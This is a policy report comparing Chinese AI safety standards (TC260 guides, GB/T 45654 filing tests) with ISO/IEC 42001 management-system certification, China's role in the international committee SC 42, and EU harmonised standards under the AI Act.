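TC260's general guide covers an AI application from planning to retirement. The January draft has five risk levels, and anyone who builds or runs an application should have a safety capability level at least as high as the application's risk level. If a hospital system were at level four, the hospital would have to replace a level-three developer that did not improve. The draft also recommends controls for taking over from the system, returning to an earlier version and shutting it down. Six further documents will adapt the general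 rules to particular sectors. 新浪网's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reports that TC260's working group voted in July on moving them to public comment.

The guide for assistant agents is more specific about actions. According to 新华网's announcement, it limits an agent to the permissions it needs and requires a person to recheck dangerous operations and, in financial services, those that move money. Assessors read documents, inspect settings and try to break in. The guide also stresses having an authoritative knowledge base. Its lead publisher promotes one of its own, so it has more of a stake in that advice than in the rest.

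### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A law can give force to a standard by referring to it, as the labelling rules do, but the effect depends on the wording. In its draft guide, TC260 tells companies to "satisfy" (满足) the mandatory GB 45438 but only to "refer to" (参考) GB/T 45654. If a future law told companies to satisfy GB/T 45654, they would have to comply, even if the standard kept the "T" that marks it as recommended. CAC already comes close to requiring compliance through the filing test.

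Government purchasing can have a similar effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission, cover the use of large models in government offices. Under the guidelines, departments should choose only products already on file with the Cyberspace Administration for common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents. Filing depends largely on GB/T 45654, so the voluntary standard becomes a condition for selling to the state.

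Under the guidelines, a supplier that wants government customers needs a filed product, even for an assistant that only drafts letters for officials, which the filing law would not normally cover. Departments should also test a model before launch, including its output, settings and connected data, and label what it produces.

The guidelines concentrate this buying power. Provinces may run models centrally and share them with lower governments, and counties should in principle use what the level above them has chosen instead of building their own. A standard in one province's contract could therefore apply to the service all its counties use. The guidelines call for national standards on technical requirements and on evaluating results. Buyers could later use these standards to choose between filed models, since the guidelines do not give a method for doing so.

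Contracts can also impose requirements directly. A Shanghai tender for government AI agents, with a maximum price of 65.98 million yuan (about US$9 million), requires the supplier to meet "XC" requirements. "XC" is very probably short for *xinchuang*, the policy of using domestic technology. The city could add a safety standard in the same way and enforce it through the contract, without help from a regulator. A private buyer can do the same, but a contract requirement binds only the supplier that signs it.

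### One minimum for everyone, or room to change

There is a strong case for mandatory labeling rules. A platform can read hidden labels automatically only if every generator writes them in the same format. A company also has little reason to label its output if its competitors do not, because some users will prefer a tool that adds no labels.

Agents create a similar problem. An agent that asks for confirmation before each payment is slower than one that does not, and customers may choose the faster product until something goes wrong. A common minimum standard would stop companies from competing by removing this step. It would also give inspectors something they can test, unlike a general duty to be safe. For example, they could run 100 simulated payments and count how often the agent asks for confirmation.

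The main objection to the agent standard is its timing. Zhao Jingwu writes that the technology, business models and division of work between companies have not yet settled. An expert who worked on the five-level guide warned against uniform requirements, because an office assistant and a medical agent need different protection. TC260 has issued a new version of its safety framework every September since 2024. If it continues, another version will appear before the agent standard is due, and perhaps a second before the standard takes effect.

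The drafters could meet much of this objection by including only duties that are unlikely to become outdated, such as limited permissions, a record of actions, a working stop control and confirmation before payments. TC260 could then put attack methods and test cases in guidance that it updates often. The planned scope is a separate problem because agents inside banks, factories and power companies may be able to do more damage than a public travel assistant. If the standard covers only public agents, the controls on these internal agents will be mainly voluntary guidance, sector regulators and buyers' contracts.

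## The international management system standard ISO/IEC 42001 in China

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation makes, records and reviews its decisions about AI, but does not set a score that models must reach. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI systems. For example, a bank that runs an AI agent only for its own staff can hire auditors to check its AI work against ISO/IEC 42001, even though it does not have to file the agent and the planned mandatory standard on agents will probably not cover it.

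### Clauses 4 to 10

Management system standards follow a plan-do-check-act cycle. An organisation plans how to reach its goals, carries out the plan, checks the results, corrects what went wrong and starts again. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*, ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar structure to ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can therefore reuse much of its existing system.

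The first three clauses contain the scope, references and definitions. The requirements are in the other seven.

| Clause | Step | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Plan | Determine its role (such as developer or user), the laws and expectations that affect it, and which activities the system covers |
| 5. Leadership | Plan | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
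| 6. Planning | Plan | Set risk criteria and objectives; design the risk and impact assessments |
| 7. Support | Do | Provide money, skilled staff and records |
| 8. Operation | Do | Carry out the assessments and apply the chosen safeguards |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Check | Monitor results, run internal audits and report to top management |
| 10. Improvement | Act | Correct failures, remove their causes and improve the system |

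The organisation chooses its own methods and scope, and may limit the scope to one part of its business. The standard, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), leaves out specific guidance on management processes by design, so one company can score its risks from 1 to 25 while another sorts them into three colours.

### Risk assessment and impact assessment

A company first writes criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. For each AI system, or group of similar systems, it then identifies what could go wrong, assesses the consequences for itself, individuals and society, and estimates how likely they are. It compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

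Suppose a company has a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and its engineers estimate that one answer in 5,000 gives a dangerous dose. If the company's criteria rule out any risk of serious injury, it must reduce the risk, perhaps by checking every dose against a pharmacy database. A designated manager then approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk. The standard does not specify how much risk is too much, so another company could write criteria under which the same error rate is acceptable. An auditor who disagreed would have no figure in the standard to cite.

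The company must also assess each system's impact on individuals, groups and societies, including the effects of foreseeable misuse. For the medicines chatbot, the assessment could cover patients who put off seeing a doctor and people who use the advice to obtain prescription drugs. It overlaps with the risk assessment but starts from the people the system affects rather than the company's own objectives. A company that did only the risk assessment could overlook harms to other people that don't affect the company itself.

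### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard contains possible safeguards, called controls. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* lists 38, which the table groups by subject. The examples come from a comparison by the American standards institute NIST, which matched controls in the standard's final draft with its own framework for managing AI risk.

| Area | Controls | Examples |
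|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | AI policy; review of the policy |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles and responsibilities; reporting of concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing power and staff |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Impact on individuals; impact on society |
| Life cycle of the system | 9 | Verification and validation; monitoring; event logs |
| Data | 5 | Quality; origin |
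| Information for others | 4 | User documentation; communication of incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Objectives for responsible use; intended use |
| Third parties | 3 | Suppliers; customers |

The ISO/IEC 42001 control on verification and validation is the most similar to the filing test. A developer must define how and when it tests its system, but can choose the number of questions and the pass mark.

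A company selects only the controls its risks require, checks them against Annex A for omissions, and adds others if necessary. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists these controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. A start-up that only calls another company's model might leave out the control on preparing training data, but it would struggle to justify excluding the one on suppliers.

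A Chinese provider could also add the 90% test from GB/T 45654 to its statement as a control of its own. Auditors would then check that the provider ran the test and acted on failures, so its certificate would depend partly on a fixed threshold. Customers can tell whether a provider has done this only by reading the statement.

ISO notes in its definition of "control" that controls may fail to have their intended effect.

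### From the first audit to yearly surveillance

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for auditing management systems. For a large-model company, the process looks like this:

1. In stage 1, auditors read the company's AI policy, risk assessments and statement of applicability. They check whether the company is ready for a full audit and point out gaps.
2. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine records to find out whether people follow the documents. They might pick one model release and trace it from the risk assessment through the test results to the manager who approved it.
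3. The company corrects the faults. It must fix major ones, such as never having carried out an internal audit, before it can receive a certificate. For minor ones, a credible plan is enough.
4. People at the certifier who did not take part in the audit review the report and decide whether to grant the certificate.
5. Auditors return at least once a calendar year, for the first time within twelve months of the decision. They look at complaints, changes, internal audits and earlier faults.
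6. In the third year, the company needs a new full audit to renew the certificate.

Auditors see only a sample of the company's work, and they do not have to ask its chatbot any questions. Model companies guard their data and code, so they may also resist showing them to auditors. Before the audit, the company must report any confidential material that it will not show. If the certifier cannot audit the management system properly without that material, the audit cannot take place until the two sides agree on access.

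### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

The rule on confidential material comes from ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). It supplements the general rules for certifiers with requirements for those that audit AI management systems. ISO published it in July 2025, a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, the standard these certifiers audit against.

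Each auditor needs a university-level education, at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need recent experience of auditing management systems and at least 24 hours of training. The audit team as a whole must know all the Annex A controls and understand machine learning. It must also be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed.

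The required one year of AI work is modest for an auditor who will question a leading developer's engineers. An audit team leader normally needs experience of three audits against ISO/IEC 42001, but until the end of 2027 three information security audits are enough. ISO presumably allowed this because few people had audited AI management when the rules came out.

The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or recommend specific solutions to them. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. It may teach public courses if it provides only generic, publicly available information. It may not outsource audits, and it needs insurance or equivalent cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

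Each certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services. A company that displays "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its chatbot's welcome screen is therefore misusing its certificate. ISO (2025) allows wider certification schemes for AI products to build on these audits, but they would need their own product requirements.

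Accreditation bodies use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess certifiers. India's accreditor, NABCB, has published its form for this, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). For each clause, the certifier lists which of its documents meets the requirement, and assessors mark it as compliant or not. The certifier must also examine its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality.

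The British accreditor UKAS granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to the certifier BSI. The announcement, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, warns of a possible "wild west" of unchecked providers of AI audits. BSI gains if customers avoid unaccredited rivals, but the concern is reasonable because an unaccredited certifier may have had no outside check of its competence.

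### The Chinese version and who holds certificates

China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as GB/T 45081-2024, a recommended national standard issued and effective on 28 November 2024. The adoption is very probably identical. A rough English translation of the foreword to the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024) calls the text "equivalent to" the international one and mentions only minimal editorial changes. It lists one, to the title, which became "Artificial intelligence – Management system" to fit the names of other Chinese standards. The clauses and annexes also match. An auditor who checks a company against one standard is therefore also checking it against the other, although foreign customers are more likely to recognise the ISO number.

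CESI led the drafting, and Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, iFlytek, the American company Rockwell Automation and the certification company Beijing CESI Certification took part. The drafters had little chance to favour themselves, because in an identical adoption they could only translate the international text.

The best-documented Chinese certificate predates the Chinese standard. CQC issued it to Alibaba Cloud on 28 August 2024 and described it as the first of its kind from IQNET, an international network of certifiers. An Alibaba Cloud executive called it proof of a high level of compliance management in AI. CQC's announcement does not give the certificate's scope, which is a serious gap for a company of this size. Alibaba Cloud rents out computing power, offers access to models and develops some itself, and the certificate could cover all or only part of this.

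The audit also took place more than ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so CQC had to choose competent auditors using only the general rules and its own criteria. On the usual three-year cycle, the certificate will need renewal by August 2027, and a new audit under the AI-specific rules would be stronger evidence.

There appears to be no public count of Chinese companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, let alone of large-model developers with them, though a customer can search CNCA's database for a particular company. It is also unclear whether CNAS now accredits certifiers specifically for this standard. 环球网 reported that CNAS was following the subject while ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 were still drafts, and that it presented certification and accreditation as ways to help organisations manage AI better.

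China also has a domestic alternative, a maturity model for AI management that CESI's slides present alongside ISO/IEC 42001. It covers strategy, governance, resources, the life cycle and application of AI systems, and safety and trustworthiness. Its five levels range from companies that manage AI only within individual projects to those whose methods other companies can copy. A buyer could use these levels to compare suppliers, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is either valid or not.

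### The Internet Society of China's guide

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to identify the laws that apply to it but does not list them. A Chinese group standard, T/ISC 0080-2025, identifies many of these laws for developers of general-purpose models. The standard, the Internet Society of China's *Guidelines for compliance management for general-purpose foundational model of artificial intelligence* (2025), took effect on 18 August 2025. CAICT heads the list of drafters, which also includes Ant Group and China Mobile's research institute.

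The guide is based on the Chinese version of ISO 37301, the international standard for managing legal compliance. It does not cite ISO/IEC 42001, but parts of it follow that standard closely, such as the rule that an impact assessment must cover deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. A company that already has an AI management system could therefore fit the guide into it without much trouble.

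Its main addition is an annex with 49 obligations. The company notes beside each one whether it applies, much as in a statement of applicability.

| Subject | Obligations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System security | 5 | Respond to security incidents within the required time |
| Cloud platform | 3 | Agree on the platform operator's duties in the contract |
| Model | 9 | Assess safety; file the algorithm; monitor the running service |
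| Data | 20 | Respect websites' rules on automated copying; train annotators |
| Safety tests | 3 | Build keyword lists and two kinds of question bank |
| Service | 8 | Label content; handle complaints; stop illegal output and report it |
| Supervision | 1 | Explain training data and algorithms to regulators |

Under the guide, a compliance team drafts the rules, takes part in risk assessments and deals with regulators, while each business department remains responsible for its own compliance. If an incident causes real harm, the company should promptly inform those affected, or publish a notice if it cannot reach them individually. Anyone may use the guide to evaluate a company, but it contains no certification procedure.

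It has weaknesses too. For the safety tests, it refers companies to TC260-003, although the national standard, GB/T 45654, had been published three months earlier and was due to take effect that November. It also keeps the duties to monitor the security of the chip and software supply chain and to steer the model towards "positive" content, both of which the national standard dropped. It is more lenient on annotation. A company must discard a batch of labelled data if more than 5% of it is illegal or unhealthy, whereas under GB/T 45654 it must discard the batch if the spot check finds any illegal content.

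The guide has no separate chapter on evaluating performance and does not require the internal audits and management reviews that make up the "check" step in ISO/IEC 42001. A company that used only the guide would have a good list of its duties but a weaker way of checking whether it was fulfilling them.

### Comparison with GB/T 45654

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | GB/T 45654 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | How an organisation manages AI, within a scope that it chooses | A generative AI service, including its model and training data |
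| Thresholds | None; the organisation sets its own criteria | Fixed, such as at least 90% qualified answers |
| Prescribed content | No list of forbidden outputs | 31 risk types, largely from Chinese law |
| Who judges | A certifier that the company selects and pays | The provider, then the provincial office and CAC in the filing |
| Legal effect | Voluntary; does not replace filing | Formally voluntary, but in practice a condition of filing |
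| After a model update | The company follows its own procedure; auditors may examine it at the next visit | The provider repeats the assessment if the update is important |

Because ISO/IEC 42001 does not define harmful content, a company can use the same certificate in Shanghai, Singapore and Frankfurt. An answer that harms China's national image is a fault under GB/T 45654, but under ISO/IEC 42001 it matters only if the company has identified it as a risk, for example because Chinese law applies to the service.

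The two standards also differ in how long their results apply. A management system certificate can remain valid through dozens of model versions because it covers the procedure for releasing them, while a qualified rate describes only one version on one set of questions. The certificate therefore provides less information about the model in use today.

ISO/IEC 42001 differs most sharply from GB/T 45654 on the qualified rate. For many other clauses of GB/T 45654, an assessor reads documents, much as an ISO auditor would.

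### A certified provider whose chatbot fails the test

A provider could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if its model fails the filing test. For example, a chatbot that gives risky answers to 12% of the test questions would fail, because only 880 answers in a sample of 1,000 would be qualified and the pass mark is 900.

If the certificate covers the chatbot, the provider has several duties:

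1. It must assess the risk behind the 12% and compare it with its own criteria.
2. If the risk is unacceptable, it must choose a treatment, such as further training or a narrower range of topics, and a manager must approve the plan.
3. It must assess how the risky answers could affect users and other people.
4. It must monitor whether the treatment works, and its internal auditors and top management must review the system.
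5. If it has broken one of its own rules, for example by releasing a version below its internal pass mark, it must find the cause and check that the correction worked.

An auditor who found no record of any decision about the risky answers would have good grounds to report a fault. If the provider had opened the chatbot to the public without filing, it would also have broken its own AI policy, which must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. But auditors work from samples and might not notice.

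The certificate would not require the provider to reach 90%. The provider could decide that 12% is acceptable for an internal tool, which would sometimes be sensible. For instance, a moderation team that uses a model to write examples of forbidden text needs risky answers to train its filters. But a careless manager could also accept a bad result for a poor reason, as long as the decision fitted the company's criteria.

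If the certificate covers only the provider's cloud platform, none of these duties apply to the chatbot. A customer who sees the certificate advertised cannot tell whether it covers the chatbot.

### A model that passes but has no process for incidents

Suppose another company's model scores 96% and passes comfortably. After launch, a user reports that the chatbot told a diabetic relative to stop taking insulin. The company has no process for handling incidents, so a customer service employee apologises and closes the complaint without anyone telling the engineers, and the chatbot keeps giving the same advice.

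The qualified rate cannot reveal this problem because it does not measure what people do after a bad answer. An assessor could find it under another part of GB/T 45654, which requires providers to handle complaints and employ monitoring staff, but might well accept an apology and a closed ticket as adequate handling.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company would have to control the problem, deal with its consequences, find its cause and look for similar faults, such as bad advice about other medicines. The controls on event logs, reporting of concerns and communication of incidents support this work. A company can leave out one of these controls if it can justify doing so, but clause 10 requires corrective action, so a company with no process for it should fail its audit.

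Which of the two companies is safer depends partly on when they are compared. If the first company removed a quarter of its remaining risky answers every three months, its rate would fall from 12% to 3.8% within a year, slightly below the second company's 4%. But the certificate does not guarantee that pace, and until the rate fell that far, the first company's users would receive more risky answers than the second's, unless filters caught them.

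### Whether process standards are evidence of safety

The best argument for process standards is that no fixed test covers every danger. TC260's list of 31 risk types has no separate entry for cyberattacks or for agents that exceed their permissions. A company that seriously assesses foreseeable misuse should find these risks itself, and it can add new ones without waiting for TC260 to revise its list. A management system also covers AI that a company uses only internally, and it produces records that inspectors can check later.

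The main argument against these certificates is that a management system may exist only on paper, like some of the policies that police inspectors found in 2026. Such a system can pass an audit if the auditors have little time or knowledge of AI. The company also sets its own criteria and scope and pays the certifier. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a particular model is safe, and somewhat better evidence that the company will notice and correct faults.

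CESI sees international standards shifting their focus from organisations towards products, with more work on accuracy, software quality and testing. That would bring them closer to the Chinese approach. But a product test becomes outdated when the product changes, so standards for organisations and for products will both remain useful.

Research on older management standards suggests that they can have modest effects. Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) found that American factories certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that those that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs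 did not. Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, so some of these differences may reflect better management from the start, although both studies tried to correct for this.

The way auditors are paid also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. The reports became more accurate, and the factories polluted less. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 assess management systems rather than pollution, but they have the same reason to please the client.

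Comparable evidence on ISO/IEC 42001 itself appears to be lacking. China would be a good place to collect it, because many providers face the same filing test. Guangdong's joint laboratory, for example, could use secret questions from its bank to test models from companies that seek certification and from similar companies that do not, before the audit and again a year later. It could also report the same simulated incident to each company and record how long each takes to fix the fault.

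## China in international standard setting, and the European comparison

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI, developed ISO/IEC 42001, and China now leads some of the committee's projects. Other countries can adopt the committee's standards word for word, which makes it easier to sell products abroad. But using the same standard does not give a Chinese test or certificate legal force elsewhere, a distinction EU law makes clearly.

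### From a proposal to a published standard

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as SAC for China, and each has one vote. The American institute ANSI runs the secretariat. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts discussed the committee's work in Singapore in April 2026, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. A standard normally goes through six steps:

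1. **Proposal.** A national body submits a form with the scope, the reasons, an outline and the name of a project leader. Members vote for twelve weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least five members must promise to take part.
2. **Preparation.** Experts in a working group write the first drafts.
3. **Committee draft.** National bodies comment, and the group revises the text until it reaches consensus.
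4. **Enquiry.** All national members of ISO and IEC may vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Approval.** If the text needed technical changes, members vote on a final draft for eight weeks.
6. **Publication.** National bodies may then adopt the standard at home.

The last steps alone can take almost a year. For ISO/IEC 5259-5, a standard on governing data quality, the project's ISO/IEC record shows that the enquiry vote closed in March 2024 and the final vote opened that October. The standard was published in February 2025. A technical specification, which suits a field that is still changing, skips the enquiry vote and needs only a two-thirds vote in the committee.

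A country "leads" a standard when its standards body proposed the project or one of its experts is the project leader or editor. The editor prepares each draft and suggests how to answer comments, and so influences the standard's structure and wording. But the editor cannot overrule the working group, and the country still has only one vote.

SC 42 members often disagree about whether a project is worth starting. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), Britain and the United States objected to opening the vote on a framework for describing machine learning models that had a Chinese editor. Seven other members abstained, and the committee opened the vote anyway. Four members objected to an Indian proposal on the quality of generative AI's output and two to a Korean one on ethics, so China was not singled out.

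### China's figures of November 2026

SAMR presented its figures on international AI standards on 24 November 2026. The table combines accounts from Xinhua (*China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026) and Jiemian.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 78 | International AI standards whose development China leads or has led |
| 29 | Those on foundations, such as data governance and trustworthiness |
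| 49 | Those for sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing |
| Nearly 400 | Chinese experts registered for AI work in ISO and IEC |
| 155 | Chinese expert registrations in SC 42 |
| 15 | National AI standards that China has published in foreign languages |

The 78 include work at very different stages. Among SAMR's examples, the first part of a series on predictive maintenance (using AI to foresee when machines will fail) has already been published. A standard on using AI to run smart cities has only become an official project, and experts from 16 countries are working on it.

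SAMR did not publish a list of the 78, but committee records confirm that China has a leading role in several projects. SC 42's resolutions of October 2024 name Chinese editors for documents on the controllability of automated AI systems and on knowledge engineering. Many countries share such work. Of the 27 editor appointments the committee renewed at that meeting, two went to Chinese experts and four each to experts from Germany, Japan and Britain.

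SESEC counted eleven Chinese-led projects in SC 42 at the end of 2025, well below SAMR's count of 29 foundational standards. SAMR probably also includes work in other committees, and China may have started more projects since then.

The 155 registrations may represent fewer than 155 people, because one expert can join several working groups. The registrations give China no extra votes, but they let it take part in every group, and experts who attend every drafting meeting can shape a text long before anyone votes on it.

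### The data quality standard in Europe

At the same press conference, CESI's vice-president Fan Kefeng said that EU bodies had adopted a Chinese-led standard on data quality and that it had become an important reference for assessing compliance with EU rules on AI, Jiemian reported. EU bodies did adopt the standard, but the adoption has less legal significance than Fan's statement suggests.

The standard is ISO/IEC 5259-4, published in July 2024. It describes how an organisation can manage the quality of data for training and evaluating models. For example, a hospital that wants a model to read X-rays would first define what images it needs, then plan how to collect them, have people label them, check the labels and correct the faults. The standard does not prescribe particular tools. Japanese, Korean and American experts edit other parts of the series.

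The European standards body CEN approved the text unchanged on 18 May 2025, according to the foreword of the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Standards bodies in 34 countries then had to adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards by November 2025. CEN is not an EU institution, and its members include Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye.

By June 2025, the joint AI committee of CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC had published 15 standards, 12 of them adopted from ISO and IEC, according to the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025).

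The adopted text does not appear to give companies legal protection under the EU's AI Act. The entry in the Estonian catalogue, EVS's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, and the European foreword does not mention a request from the European Commission. Companies can use the standard to organise their data work, but they must show separately that their data meet the Act's requirements.

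### The guideline on generative AI risks

SAMR also announced that China and several other countries were writing a guideline on generative AI risks such as deepfakes and "poisoned" models. SAMR called it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI.

China drafted the proposal in April 2024. SAC's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024) lists An Qing of Alibaba as the proposed project leader. SAC argued that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls specifically for generative AI and that existing standards do not specify which party should address which risk. For example, a company that builds an app on someone else's model cannot remove bad examples from that model's training data.

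The first risk on SAC's list is easier access to knowledge about malicious software and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 31 risk types in GB/T 45654 do not specifically cover this. The list also includes hallucinations, leaks of sensitive information, copyright infringement, manipulation of people who rely too heavily on AI, and attacks through prompts. It does not include political content. China is therefore proposing guidance abroad that covers severe risks more broadly than its domestic test and is easier for other countries to accept.

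The project has moved more slowly than planned:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| SAC's draft proposal | April 2024 |
| Vote on starting the project | 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025 |
| Start of the project | 12 February 2025 |
| Planned consultation on the committee draft | 20 August 2025 |
| Actual start of that consultation | 8 May 2026 |
| Planned publication | 20 January 2027 |

The planned dates come from SAC's proposal. The voting dates come from the ballot form of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the project's start date from the German standards body DIN, and the start of the consultation from the project's ISO/IEC record. The consultation began more than eight months late, and a similar delay would push publication to autumn 2027. The guideline is a technical specification that offers guidance, so a company could not fail an audit for ignoring it.

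Neither Xinhua nor Jiemian names the partner countries. ISO requires several countries to take part in every project, and this one belongs to a working group with an Irish convenor, so "jointly developed" is true but not very informative. The claim to be first is plausible within SC 42, though the margin was small. The vote on India's proposal about the quality of generative AI's output opened on 11 November 2024, less than two weeks after the vote on China's, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications*.

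### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Voluntary standards gain force differently in the EU than in China. The AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The European Commission asks European standards bodies to write technical standards that show how to meet those requirements. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

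The text is then a harmonised standard with legal effect. If a provider follows it, authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not. This is called a presumption of conformity. The provider may use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

No Chinese law states how compliance with GB/T 45654 counts in the filing, whereas EU law states the benefit of complying with a harmonised standard and the limits of that benefit. CAC reviews public chatbots before launch, while the providers of most high-risk systems in the EU assess their own products.

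### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a provider has met this duty.

CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 for Article 17 of the EU AI Act mainly because ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies set their own criteria, including how much bias a recruitment tool may show. In the October 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025), "quality" means compliance with the Act, so a provider that tolerated illegal discrimination could not defend itself by pointing to its own risk criteria.

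The draft also has separate clauses on legal compliance strategy, the monitoring of systems after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex shows which of its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company already certified to that standard could draw on its existing risk assessments, training records and internal audits instead of starting again.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard for the EU AI Act, on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and other subjects are to follow. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 does not test how a particular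 system performs.

### The Act's new timetable

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the rules apply to it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

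A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk under the EU AI Act, but the company behind its model has separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission published a code of practice for these duties in July 2025, and the World Internet Conference describes it as a quasi-standard. A Chinese developer may therefore have to follow the code for its model, while a European company that builds a hiring tool on that model follows EN 18286.

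### What a Chinese company can reuse

The AI Act applies to Chinese companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and they can use EN 18286 on the same terms as European companies. Their Chinese documents vary in how useful they are for EU compliance.

| Document or practice | Practical use in the EU | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| CAC filing number | Shows that the service completed filing in China | None |
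| Filing test results | Answers on discrimination could help in a study of bias | No presumption of conformity |
| Performance results under GB/T 45288 | Evidence of accuracy, if the tasks match the product's purpose | No presumption of conformity |
| CESI or CAICT certificate | Sales material; the full test report is more useful | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Customers may accept it, and much of the work carries over | No presumption of conformity |
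| Management system that follows EN 18286 | Framework for meeting Article 17 | Presumption for the requirements it covers |

Chinese test data are easier to reuse in Europe than Chinese certificates. A provider that assesses its own system can include any sound test in its technical file, including one from a Chinese laboratory. A company selling a hiring tool in Germany could reuse its records of where the training data came from, but it would need new tests on German applications, because a 96% qualified rate on Chinese questions would be little evidence of how the tool treats applicants in Germany.

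Some systems, including certain biometric systems and many medical devices, need an outside assessment. Only bodies designated under the Act may carry it out, and only for the types of AI their designation covers. The EU could authorise Chinese bodies through a mutual recognition agreement, but it appears to have no such agreement with China on AI. A European assessor could read a CESI report, but would have to reach its own decision.

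China's content-labelling rules partly match those in the Act. The Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form, and services already on the market in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The hidden label in GB 45438 is machine-readable, so a Chinese image generator is already partway to complying. But the Act also requires marking to be as robust as is technically feasible, and a label that disappears in a screenshot may not be robust enough.

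Common test methods would make more results reusable. Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, and SC 42 and ISO's committee on conformity assessment are working on a framework for AI certification schemes. With both in place, governments would still have to agree to accept one another's certificates.

### Shared rules or market advantage

SAMR says China's work turns industrial experience into "global public goods", and SC 42 provides some evidence for this. European standards bodies accepted the data quality standard unchanged, and the proposed guidance on generative AI addresses dangers that concern many governments. Anyone can use these texts, including competitors of Chinese companies, and other countries can vote against them.

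Chinese officials are equally open about commercial aims. SAMR said that the 15 translated national standards, on subjects such as large models and server performance, should make certification cheaper for Chinese companies that sell computing power and models abroad. It plans to translate 78 national standards (separate from the 78 international standards) into 12 languages. Khmer and Lao versions already exist. China has also started joint projects on AI standards with Cambodia and Laos and signed a memorandum on standards with Russia.

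The World Internet Conference notes that developing countries often adopt other countries' standards because they lack the resources to write their own. Doing so might give them a usable test sooner, but they would have had little say in what it measures. If Laos adopted a Chinese test for large models, Alibaba could perhaps submit an existing test report, while a French competitor would have to pay for a new test.

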